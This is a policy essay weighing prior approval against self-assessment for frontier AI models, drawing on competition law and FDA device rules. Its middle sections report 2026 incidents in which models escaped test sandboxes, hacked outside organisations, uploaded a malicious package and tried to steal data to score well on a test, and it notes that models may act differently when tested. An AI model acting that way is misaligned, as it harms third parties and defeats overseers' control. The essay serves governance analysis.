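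3. Approval seldom catches serious harm.
4. The authority can find harm later and undo it.
5. Penalties deter.
6. Firms can judge their own cases.

By 1999, prior approval in competition law added little because the rules were clear, the regulator was overloaded and cartels were going undetected. It was reasonably safe to remove because the harm could be reversed, firms could be deterred from breaking the rules, and they could judge their own compliance. Proof that an AI licence would be slow or unreliable would not by itself show that self-assessment is better, because approval can work badly for an activity that is still too dangerous to leave to later checks.

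### Tests that change within months

The four conditions for exemption were the same in 2004 as in 1962, so each court ruling in between helped firms apply them. AI developers have no such fixed test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with 40 exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the company also measured whether the model could find previously unknown software flaws. A licensing rule built around the 40 exercises would have been out of date within a year and a half.

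Experts also disagree about what such tests prove. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models. Most official AI standards date from before general-purpose models and assume a narrower system. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse what they build.

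*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares frontier models with medicines. Drug regulators know from long experience that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can estimate the risk from large trials. Nobody has comparable indicators for a model that might help cause a catastrophe. Tests also tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

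AI developers and regulators are still working out what to test, whereas disputes over the European competition rules are about how to apply a settled test to a particular contract. A competition lawyer could object that the European rules were never very clear. Goldschmidt and Lanz found many contradictions in them, and lawyers still cannot say how much evidence the indispensability condition requires.

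Unclear rules also count against licensing, because officials would have to decide applications with the same immature tests. Checking models after release may still work if experience reveals mistakes that nobody could foresee, but only if the authority can undo a bad release.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approving frontier models exist yet, but they think regulators could create them through experience with lighter rules. American drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. European competition law instead began with approval and used it to gain experience. The American route has a serious weakness for AI. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, it may be hard to recover if one of the most severe risks materialises while the regulator is still learning.

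### Few developers, many applications

The Commission had 37,450 cases in 1967 because firms throughout the six countries could notify their contracts. But very few companies train frontier models. If ten developers each released six new models a year, an authority would receive 60 applications, about a quarter of the number of mergers firms notified to the Commission in an average year between 1990 and 2015.

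The number of applications would be much larger for products built on these models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other companies can change a model's abilities and risks after release, for example by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own. If companies adapted each of the 60 models in 500 ways, and the law treated every version as a new product, the authority would receive 30,000 applications a year, close to the entire backlog of 1967. The fear of overload is therefore justified for products built on frontier models, but not for the models themselves.

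Even 60 applications could overwhelm a small office if each one took enough work. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for break-ins by its own models and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million. Spread over 60 models, that would be $250,000 each, even if the centre did nothing else. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

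More money would solve more of the problem in AI licensing than it would have in competition law. The Commission feared that a quicker, more reliable procedure would attract more notifications. A better AI authority would not have many more frontier models to review, because only a few companies can afford to build them. This could change if training becomes much cheaper, though Carpenter and Ezell note that compute providers may be able to detect large unreported training runs.

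Even a well-funded authority may be too slow. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers work in cycles of months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Supporters of approval share this concern. Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, and Mark and Scher (2025) warn in their legal analysis, *Governing AI R&D*, that the procedures US agencies must follow may be too slow for AI.

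The Commission's merger reviews are a precedent alongside aircraft reviews. An AI authority could work to a short deadline, as the Commission does, if its tests could produce useful results in that time. When they could not, it would have to refuse approval or extend the deadline.

### Break-ins during testing

Notification under competition law missed the worst infringements because cartels kept them secret, but a developer cannot sell access to a model while hiding it from the authority. An approval requirement would therefore cover the most capable models as well as the harmless ones, which is a considerable advantage over notification. Approval could still fail if the danger arose before the developer applied or if the tests missed it, both of which happened in 2026.

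On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two models, one of them unreleased, were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

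Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during exercises in which they had to attack a fictional target. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. The model then used login details from one of them to reach further systems at a security company. In the third, an internal research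 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic later reran parts of this test, and the model continued its attack in most reruns.

A licence for deployment would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during the kind of tests that developers run before release. If an authority required more of these tests, developers would have more opportunities to make the same mistake. Moving the tests to a public laboratory would not remove the danger either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the British government's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

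Supporters of licensing could reply that the law should control testing and internal use as well as release. A licence could require sealed test environments and constant monitoring. These measures would address the open connection, but the law could require them without requiring approval, as it does with many workplace safety rules.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had also failed to warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. An authority that relied on the same audits would probably have missed the problem too. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

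An approval system for frontier models would at least review the models that matter, but with current tests it might approve a dangerous one. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on what happens after a mistake.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off everyone's access. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's export directive. The directive covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States, and Anthropic found it too complicated to separate them from other users. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, reports that the model returned some weeks later with stricter safeguards. The shutdown disrupted businesses that relied on the model, but it showed that a developer can quickly reverse a hosted release.

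A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, pass on copies and train it further to remove its safeguards. Researchers are looking for ways to make models resist such training, but Carpenter and Ezell say it is an open question how much these methods will help. If an authority later ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the order would stop new downloads from the developer's own site but leave existing copies in use.

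Suppose a model has a 90% chance of benefiting the public by €100 million a year and a 10% chance of costing it €1.5 billion a year, for five years. If the developer hosts the model and can shut it down after a month when it turns out badly, the expected result is

0.9 × €500 million − 0.1 × €125 million = +€437.5 million.

If the developer publishes the weights and nobody can stop the harm, the expected result is

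0.9 × €500 million − 0.1 × €7.5 billion = −€300 million.

On these figures, an authority should allow the hosted version and block publication of the weights. As in the earlier merger example, a block requires a negative expected effect as well as irreversibility, so the authority should allow publication of a weaker model that will probably do more good than harm, even though nobody can recall it.

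The example assumes that harm builds up month by month. If someone uses a hosted model to shut down a power grid, the developer can prevent a second attack but cannot undo the first. For sudden and severe harm, a hosted release may be nearly as irreversible as a published one. Thieves can also turn a hosted model into a published one by stealing its weights. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with failed medicines, which sit on the shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use them.

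The law can treat publishing a model's weights separately from offering online access to it. Mark and Scher discuss separate approvals for each, and another for training. Requiring prior approval only for publishing weights would deal with the clearest case of irreversible harm and let most releases go ahead without it.

Castro objects that controls on American companies would not stop other countries from releasing open-weight models that anyone can download. The argument is strong if the foreign models are about as capable as the one under review, because blocking that model would keep very little from attackers. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of its foreign rivals. Open weights also help defenders. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, run on its own machines, to counter the attack, according to TechCentral.ie.

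An authority can undo harm only after someone has noticed it. In competition law, customers, shut-out rivals and confessing cartel members often report it. Those harmed by an AI model may not know that anything has happened. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into had not detected the break-in, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its first account. A fourth break-in, from January, was discovered only in August, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

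Outsiders do catch some problems. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, and the June directive followed a report from another company that had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But a competitor can examine only the models it has access to, and it may gain commercially from reporting a rival. A competitor could not have seen Anthropic's test logs. The chance of finding harm later therefore depends heavily on the developer's records and on whether the developer reviews them.

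### A cap of 3% of turnover

In the earlier deterrence example, a firm with a turnover of €2 billion stood to gain €10 million from a violation and had a 10% chance of being caught. Competition law's cap of 10% of turnover was high enough to deter it. The AI Act's cap of 3% reduces the largest possible fine to €60 million and the expected fine to €6 million, so the violation becomes profitable. To deter this firm, the authority would need to raise the chance of detection to about 17%.

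Enforcement after deployment could plausibly deter violations by frontier developers. The European Commission has only a few developers to watch and can demand their documents and test their models. If it caught half of all violations, the expected fine would rise to €30 million. But in a race to release the best model, the gain from cutting corners may be far larger than €10 million, and no fine based on turnover can match a harm that exceeds the value of the whole company.

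Taking a model off the market may be a stronger threat than a fine. The developer loses revenue at once, its customers try competing products, and the loss continues until the authority is satisfied. The threat works best against developers that sell access to hosted models, because those that give their weights away have less revenue to lose.

Licensing also creates an incentive that fines don't. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. The incentive seems to weaken once a product is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and after five years they had completed only 26. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would soon face the licensing authority again.

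Penalties do not work well against dangers that a company does not know about. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet, so neither had weighed the gain from leaving the connection open against a fine. The threat of a fine might have made them check more carefully, but it could also make developers reluctant to search their own records, since disclosing what they find may lead to an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their models' break-ins, and Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both.

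### Developers' judgement of their own models

The best evidence that a developer can assess its own model comes from April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old bug in the security-focused system OpenBSD. Anthropic let a limited group of partners use the model to find and repair software weaknesses.

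*Behold Mythos!* reports that two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and offered Mythos 5 first to selected partners. Self-assessment worked in this case. The company recognised a danger before release, gave up general sales of its best model for a time, and gave defenders a head start. But this was a single decision by one company, which had largely written the standard it applied. Another developer with the same test results might have released the model.

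The company's assessment of the break-ins was less reliable. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to a failure in how the models had learned to behave, mainly because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

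Anthropic corrected itself within weeks and published its mistakes, which many companies would not have done. But outsiders had a large part in this: Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found the January incident while preparing records for METR. OpenAI's judgement also looks doubtful, since Axios reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks before its models entered Hugging Face's systems. The European Commission's AI Office thought the documents that both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

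The two laundries in the earlier example could assess their joint plant because engineers could calculate the cost of washing a kilogram of linen. An AI developer knows its model better than any official does, but it cannot calculate how the model will behave in untested situations, and neither could an official with the same test results. The 2026 incidents therefore support giving outside evaluators access to a developer's records more clearly than they support giving officials the final decision.

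### Political control with and without a licence

Requiring approval also gives a government power over the companies that need it. An authority that licenses AI models can stop a release by not acting on the application. Participants in the European debate about notification had less reason to consider this power, because firms could carry out their agreements while the Commission examined them.

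Castro argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a company needs permission, and gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The government would have had much more leverage in that dispute if it could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Castro also compares AI models to speech and publishing, for which the United States has long rejected prior approval, and would prefer to give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

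The comparison with speech has some legal force, but it probably does not rule out licensing. Mark and Scher conclude that the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if the protection applies, they expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. They also think agencies could not require approval unless Congress passed a new law giving them that power.

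Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes an FDA for AI, but argues that the government's informal control of releases has become "a licensing system in disguise" and is in some ways worse than a formal one. In Londoño's account, the government based the export controls on verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Neither company could consult a published standard for what made a model too dangerous. A formal authority would at least have to give reasons that the company and outside scientists could challenge.

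Sexton describes the same episode similarly and concludes that the United States needs mandatory vetting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, but the government treated it very differently. Sexton admits that a future administration could abuse a formal power too. Private auditors might be better protected from politicians, but developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Anthropic itself has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

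Londoño and Sexton agree that Congress should replace improvised decisions with clear rules, but differ on whether those rules should include a check before every major release. The Fable 5 episode weakens Castro's case against licensing, because the government stopped a model for political or security reasons without a licensing law. Such a law would not necessarily prevent this, however. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, a developer could obtain a licence and still receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. The danger of political abuse is a good reason for published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, whichever arrangement a country chooses.

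### Minor updates and downstream applications

The argument for self-assessment is stronger for a minor update, one that corrects or improves a model without making it more capable in dangerous areas. The developer can run the same tests on both versions and compare the results, which is easier than deciding whether a new model is safe in absolute terms. A developer that hosts the model can also restore the old version if something goes wrong. The main weakness is that further training can have unexpected effects, so an update that looks minor may not be.

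The competition-law argument is stronger still for most downstream applications. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to draft appointment letters. The hospital knows its patients and procedures better than an AI authority would, and a patient who receives a letter with the wrong date can complain to the hospital, which can correct it. The hospital can probably pay for any damage. But it cannot assess the underlying model. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies using a model often lack the developer's expertise, resources and access to information about it. A hidden flaw in the model could also affect thousands of applications at once, even if every company had assessed its own use correctly.

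| Premise | New frontier models | Minor updates | Downstream applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are clear from long practice | No. Tests change within months | Partly. The developer can compare the new version with the old | Partly. Some fields, such as medical devices, have established rules |
| Approval overwhelms the authority | No, if it has enough money and staff | Yes, if every update needs approval | Yes |
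| Approval seldom catches serious harm | Uncertain. The authority would see the right models, but tests can miss dangers | Probably, since most updates are harmless | Probably, since most applications are harmless |
| The authority can find harm later and undo it | Partly for hosted models. No for published weights | Usually for hosted models. No for published weights | Usually, unless the flaw is in the underlying model |
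| Penalties deter | Doubtful with a cap of 3% and very large possible harm | More likely, because the developer gains less from cutting corners | Usually, because the company can pay for most of the harm |
| Firms can judge their own cases | Only partly, as the 2026 incidents showed | Usually, if they test both versions | Yes for their own use. No for the underlying model |

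## Conditions for replacing approval, and how to design the change

American medical device law contains a test for ending approval of a whole class of products, which an AI licensing law could adapt for deployments such as minor updates to hosted models. Most medium-risk devices need clearance from the FDA, which has to agree that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* explains that before exempting a type of device from this review, the agency considers whether the type has a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, how safely and effectively it performs, and how later changes could affect its safety.

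In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt from 510(k) review four types of AI software that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise suspected disease. Manufacturers would have judged the risk of each device themselves and chosen a plan to monitor it after sale. The FDA refused in April 2026. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate those plans. Several of the FDA's other reasons would apply equally to an AI licensing authority.

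### Five conditions and how to measure them

Five conditions together would justify ending approval for a class: reviewers agree with one another, their reviews rarely change the outcome, someone notices harm in time to undo it, the authority can inspect and punish, and the class is stable. The authority can measure each condition while approval is still in force, but every measure can be misleading.

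Agreement between officials matters because a developer cannot predict an official's judgement if two officials would judge the same file differently. The authority can test this by giving a sample of applications to two teams that work separately. The percentage of files on which they agree will be high whenever most applications pass. Two teams that each reject five files out of 100 agree on at least 90, even if they never reject the same one. A better measure is the share of files rejected by one team that the other also rejects. Reviewers who rely on the same flawed tests can also agree and all be wrong. Using AI systems as reviewers may not help, because *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence, mainly from preprints, that AI judges from different model families share errors.

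To find out whether reviews change the outcome, the authority has to compare what developers first proposed with what it finally allowed. Looking only at final decisions can make reviews seem like a formality. For example, in one category of radiology software, every application that the FDA cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of deficient test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers had obtained clearance for similar software before.

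Even an authority that approves 98 of 100 applications without changes may be preventing a lot of harm. Carpenter and Ezell explain that firms test more when a regulator sets a higher bar for release than they would set themselves. Developers may have repaired or dropped 30 dangerous models before applying because they knew an official would review them. If approval ended, some models like these might reach the public.

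A pilot could help to distinguish developers who are careful anyway from those who are careful only because they expect review. For six months, the authority could exempt a randomly chosen half of all updates from prior review, tell the developers before they start work, and examine both halves afterwards. If the exempt updates were clearly worse, the threat of review had been making developers more careful. The pilot would probably understate the difference, because developers who want approval to end have a reason to behave well during the pilot.

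A low number of reported incidents may mean that harm is going undetected. In January 2021 the US health department proposed to exempt more than 80 types of device from review, including some AI imaging software, largely because the FDA's database held few or no reports of harm from them. The department withdrew the proposal that April. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that the database cannot capture a gradual decline in a device's accuracy, because a decline is not an event that anyone has to report. The Harrison.ai petition argued that radiologists readily notice changes that make the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, saying that doctors often need a biopsy to tell whether software was right to mark a spot on a mammogram as suspicious.

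An AI authority could measure detection better by planting harmless faults, such as test accounts that try to misuse a model, and recording how many the developer's monitoring catches and how quickly. It could test reversibility by having the developer restore the previous version in a drill. Both tests would still mostly cover the kinds of failure that officials have already thought of.

The power to inspect and punish is easier to check. The authority can record how often surprise inspections produce the logs it needs and lead to a finding within, say, 60 days. It can also record whether the penalties it collects exceed what developers gained from their violations. The number of inspections is a poor measure because officials can raise it by checking paperwork. A year without penalties is ambiguous, since developers may have complied or the authority may have been unable to prove violations.

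A class is stable if last year's tests still predict which of this year's releases will cause trouble. Steady test scores can make a class look stable when it isn't, because the questions may no longer be hard enough to show differences between models. If the approved model solves 97% of a set of hacking exercises and its successor solves 98%, the two look almost identical, though the successor may be far better at harder tasks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) observes that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even deployed, which is why governments have used computing power as a stand-in for capability.

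The first two conditions concern whether approval still adds anything, and the other three concern whether ending it is safe. An authority should require all five before replacing approval. Publishing a model's weights, for example, fails the reversibility condition, so it should still need approval however closely reviewers agree about it.

### How much a clean record proves

A record of approvals without a serious failure sounds like strong evidence for ending approval, but the number of cases limits what it can prove. Let p be the probability that a release fails seriously. If all releases have the same p and do not affect one another, the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

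(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of 60 new models a year.

| Comparable reviews without a serious failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 60 new models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Six months |
| 60 | About 5% | One year |
| 300 | About 1% | Five years |
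| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 50 years |

Thirty clean reviews in a row are weak evidence of safety, because the authority would see them about a fifth of the time even if one release in 20 were dangerous.

The result also depends on what the authority counts as a failure. If it counts only what goes wrong after its own review, it learns how safe reviewed releases are, but it needs to know how safe releases would be under self-assessment. It should also count every release that the developer judged safe but the authority stopped or changed for a serious reason, because self-assessment would have let those through.

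Undetected failures weaken the evidence further. If the authority notices only half of all serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean reviews is 2% instead of 1%. Recent releases should also count for less, because problems take time to surface, as the late discovery of Anthropic's January break-in showed. A record with one failure is still useful, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% after 300 reviews.

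Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm. At 60 releases a year, it would allow one serious failure about every 20 months. That may be acceptable if a failure means a week of faulty answers, but not if it means a successful attack on a power grid. An authority would need 30,000 clean reviews to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and no regulator of frontier models will ever have that many. For the worst harms, an exemption therefore has to rest on evidence that the exempt models cannot cause them.

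The formula also assumes that the reviews are comparable, but successive models can differ in training data, abilities and safeguards, so the probability of failure can change from release to release. It may well rise as models become more capable, in which case a clean record mostly describes weaker models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on models that developers retrain for particular tasks, similarly argues that one checkpoint, or saved version of a model, does not describe the next. The paper adds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's rules on planned changes explicitly calls for a failure rate.

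Updates to a single model have the opposite problem, because they are so similar that they may share a hidden flaw. Thirty updates with the same flaw are closer to one observation than to 30. An authority could reduce both problems by counting updates separately from new models, sampling from several developers, and restarting the count when a developer replaces the underlying model.

### A sample exemption for updates

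Consider a country that requires approval for every new frontier model and wants to exempt minor updates. Its rule might read as follows, with figures that the authority would have to adjust after trials:

1. Scope. The exemption covers an update to an approved model that the developer runs on its own computers, if the developer can restore the previous version within one hour.
2. Capability ceiling. On every hazard test that the authority lists, the update may score at most three percentage points above the version that the authority last examined.
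3. Excluded changes. The exemption does not apply if the developer publishes the weights, replaces the underlying model, weakens a safeguard, connects the model to new kinds of tools, or gives it more computing time for a task.
4. Filing. Before release, the developer sends the authority a description of the change and the test results. It does not have to wait for a reply.
5. Random audit. The authority repeats the tests on every update in the first year, and afterwards on at least one in ten, which it picks at random. It finishes each audit within 30 days.
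6. Expiry. The exemption ends after 18 months unless the authority renews it and publishes its reasons.
7. Withdrawal. The authority may suspend the exemption for an update or a developer at once if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger. After 30 days, the developer gets the exemption back unless the authority has published evidence that the update breaks a condition.

The ceiling is measured from the last version the authority examined. If developers could measure each update from the one before, ten updates of three points each would add 30 points without any official noticing. An audit counts as an examination only if the authority says so, because a series of audits could otherwise raise the ceiling in the same way.

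Auditing every update in the first year gives the authority evidence quickly. If ten developers each file 30 updates that year, it will have 300 results, compared with 30 if it audits one in ten. The smaller sample can still deter violations, because a developer that breaks the conditions in all of 12 monthly updates has about a 72% chance of being audited at least once. The withdrawal clause lets the authority act on suspicion for a month, because a rule that required it to prove the whole case first would probably go unused, as in competition law.

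The update from the first section, which improves a model's programming ability and repairs a flaw in its safety rules, would not qualify. Suppose the approved model finds 31 of the 100 weaknesses that the authority has hidden in test programs, and the updated model finds 44. Because of that 13-point difference, the developer has to apply for approval. If the developer can train the repair separately, it can release the repair the same day and hold back only the new programming ability.

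A second developer updates its model to correct its grammar in Portuguese. It runs the required tests only in English, and the hazard scores barely move, so it files the results and releases the update that morning. Three weeks later, an auditor repeats the tests in Portuguese and finds that the model now answers dangerous requests that the approved version refused. The authority suspends the exemption for the update, and the developer restores the old version within the hour. The rule limited the damage but left the public exposed for three weeks, and the authority would have to add other languages to its tests.

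In the third update, the developer changes a setting, without any training, so that the model can work on a task for ten hours instead of ten minutes. Its scores at the old time limit stay the same. The update still needs approval because extra computing time is on the list of excluded changes, and the authority would want to repeat the hazard tests at the new limit.

### Change control plans for medical AI

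The FDA lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device obtain permission for future updates together with the device itself, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If an update follows the plan and meets its criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If the update fails the criteria, the FDA's guidance recommends that the manufacturer record it and not release it.

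A plan may cover new types of input, retraining, or a slight extension of the device's use, for example to another group of patients, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). A plan does not give the manufacturer unrestricted permission to let a device learn on its own, put it to new uses or replace the model. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) told clients that a plan can get improvements to market considerably sooner if they make the changes exactly as planned.

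*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that it did not perform worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

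Medical plans set a minimum for accuracy because the main danger is that an update makes the device less accurate. The sample exemption instead sets a maximum for harmful capability, since the main danger is that a frontier model becomes better at something harmful. A minimum is easier to enforce because a manufacturer benefits from showing that its software performs well, while an AI developer that wants to stay under a maximum benefits from a test that fails to bring out its model's full ability. This makes the audits in the sample exemption more important.

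Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies probably selected devices differently, but the great majority of devices in both had no plan.

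Dabek and colleagues called this a missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to describe their updates years ahead. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) note in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot do this, and that in practice a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. In October 2026 the FDA published hypothetical examples of plans for new kinds of device (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026), which may make its decisions easier to predict.

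The public also learns less than it should. Only 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had public information on all four elements the FDA recommends, including how the manufacturer will tell users about changes. Both studies counted plans rather than the updates that followed, so they provide evidence about demand for the procedure but not about its safety.

A frontier developer would find it even harder to list its updates in advance, because further training can have unintended effects. The sample exemption avoids this problem by limiting the results of an update and a few kinds of change, while leaving the developer free to choose how it trains. The FDA may be moving in a similar direction for generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper suggests manufacturers could rerun the same benchmarks on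 a modified device.

Both the American and the European versions keep the first review. An FDA order of June 2026 created a category for imaging software with a change control plan. Later products of this type can use a shorter route to market, but their makers still have to submit them for review and list past versions on the label (PolicyRisk, *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system does not need a new assessment after a change if the provider described that change in the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the EU's medical device rules.

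### What to do while approval lasts

An authority that intends to exempt a class later should record what it learns during the approval period. Unlike the Commission with its comfort letters, it should publish its reasons for every decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Refusals and withdrawn applications matter most, because they show developers where the limit lies. The FDA did not start large-scale publication of its refusal letters for new drugs until 2025. For exemptions, the summary of a change control plan that the FDA recommends is a good model. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes this summary as covering the planned changes, the tests, the results an update has to achieve, and how users will hear about the update.

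The authority should also prepare its staff before the applications stop. If 40 people review models and minor updates take up half their time, exempting those updates frees the equivalent of 20 posts. The law could reserve these posts for audits and investigations, since a finance ministry may otherwise cut them to save money. The authority could also train the reviewers to search logs and reconstruct incidents, which is different work from reading an application. The filing duty replaces part of the information the authority loses, and audits let it check whether the filings are true.

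Some developers will not know whether a new kind of update qualifies. Guidance helps them only if, unlike the Commission's letters after 2004, it arrives quickly and protects them. The authority could promise to answer within 20 working days, be bound by its answer for the update described, and publish the answer for other developers.

It would be sensible to exempt minor updates to hosted models first, because they are the easiest to reverse, and to extend the exemption only after a full cycle of audits. Harrison.ai's petition asked for a larger step. The FDA replied that success with one device does not show that a manufacturer will follow suitable procedures for the next. An AI developer with ten approved models would face the same objection if it asked to have its eleventh exempted.

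### Triggers that bring approval back

The exemption also needs rules for ending early. One trigger is a capability jump like that of Claude Mythos Preview, since other developers can expect to reach similar abilities later. Once any model passes a listed danger level, a law could again require approval for updates to every model within a set distance of that level. The authority would then have six months to write new tests and decide whether to restore the exemption.

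Since the first developer to reach the danger level may not report it, the trigger should also respond to the authority's own tests, findings from outside researchers and serious incidents. Computing power can serve as an additional warning, though it would miss a jump in capability that came from a better training method. Belfield suggests that, as risks increase, a duty to notify the government of large training runs could grow into a duty to assess their risks and eventually into prior approval, which is the same mechanism in the other direction.

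Audit results can also trigger a return to approval, and the authority can calculate how often this trigger will be wrong. Suppose approval returns when at least two of 30 random audits find a serious breach. If 1% of updates are in breach, approval would return by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 82% if 10% are in breach. A threshold of one breach would be too sensitive, because it would end the exemption about a quarter of the time even at a 1% breach rate. These figures assume that audits detect every breach in the updates they examine.

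If the authority reinstates the approval requirement for updates already in use, developers of hosted models could keep the current version running and apply for approval within three months, unless the authority has specific evidence against that version. Shutting down all exempt updates at once would hurt users who depend on them and make officials reluctant to reinstate the requirement.

### The political difficulty of reversal

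Critics of exemptions can argue that political pressure would prevent any of these triggers from working, because companies build their business on an exemption and then defend it, while the people it endangers may not know it exists. American food law supports this view. A 1958 statute exempted ingredients from approval if experts generally recognise them as safe, and companies have been able to decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. PolicyRisk records that the FDA did not propose requiring companies to submit a notice until 2026, and the proposal would not restore the approval requirement.

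When legislators do tighten the rules, they often do so because people have died. The US drug law of 1938 followed a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people, and the amendments of 1962 followed thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. If legislators waited for a similar disaster before tightening AI rules, they would lose much of the benefit of checking beforehand.

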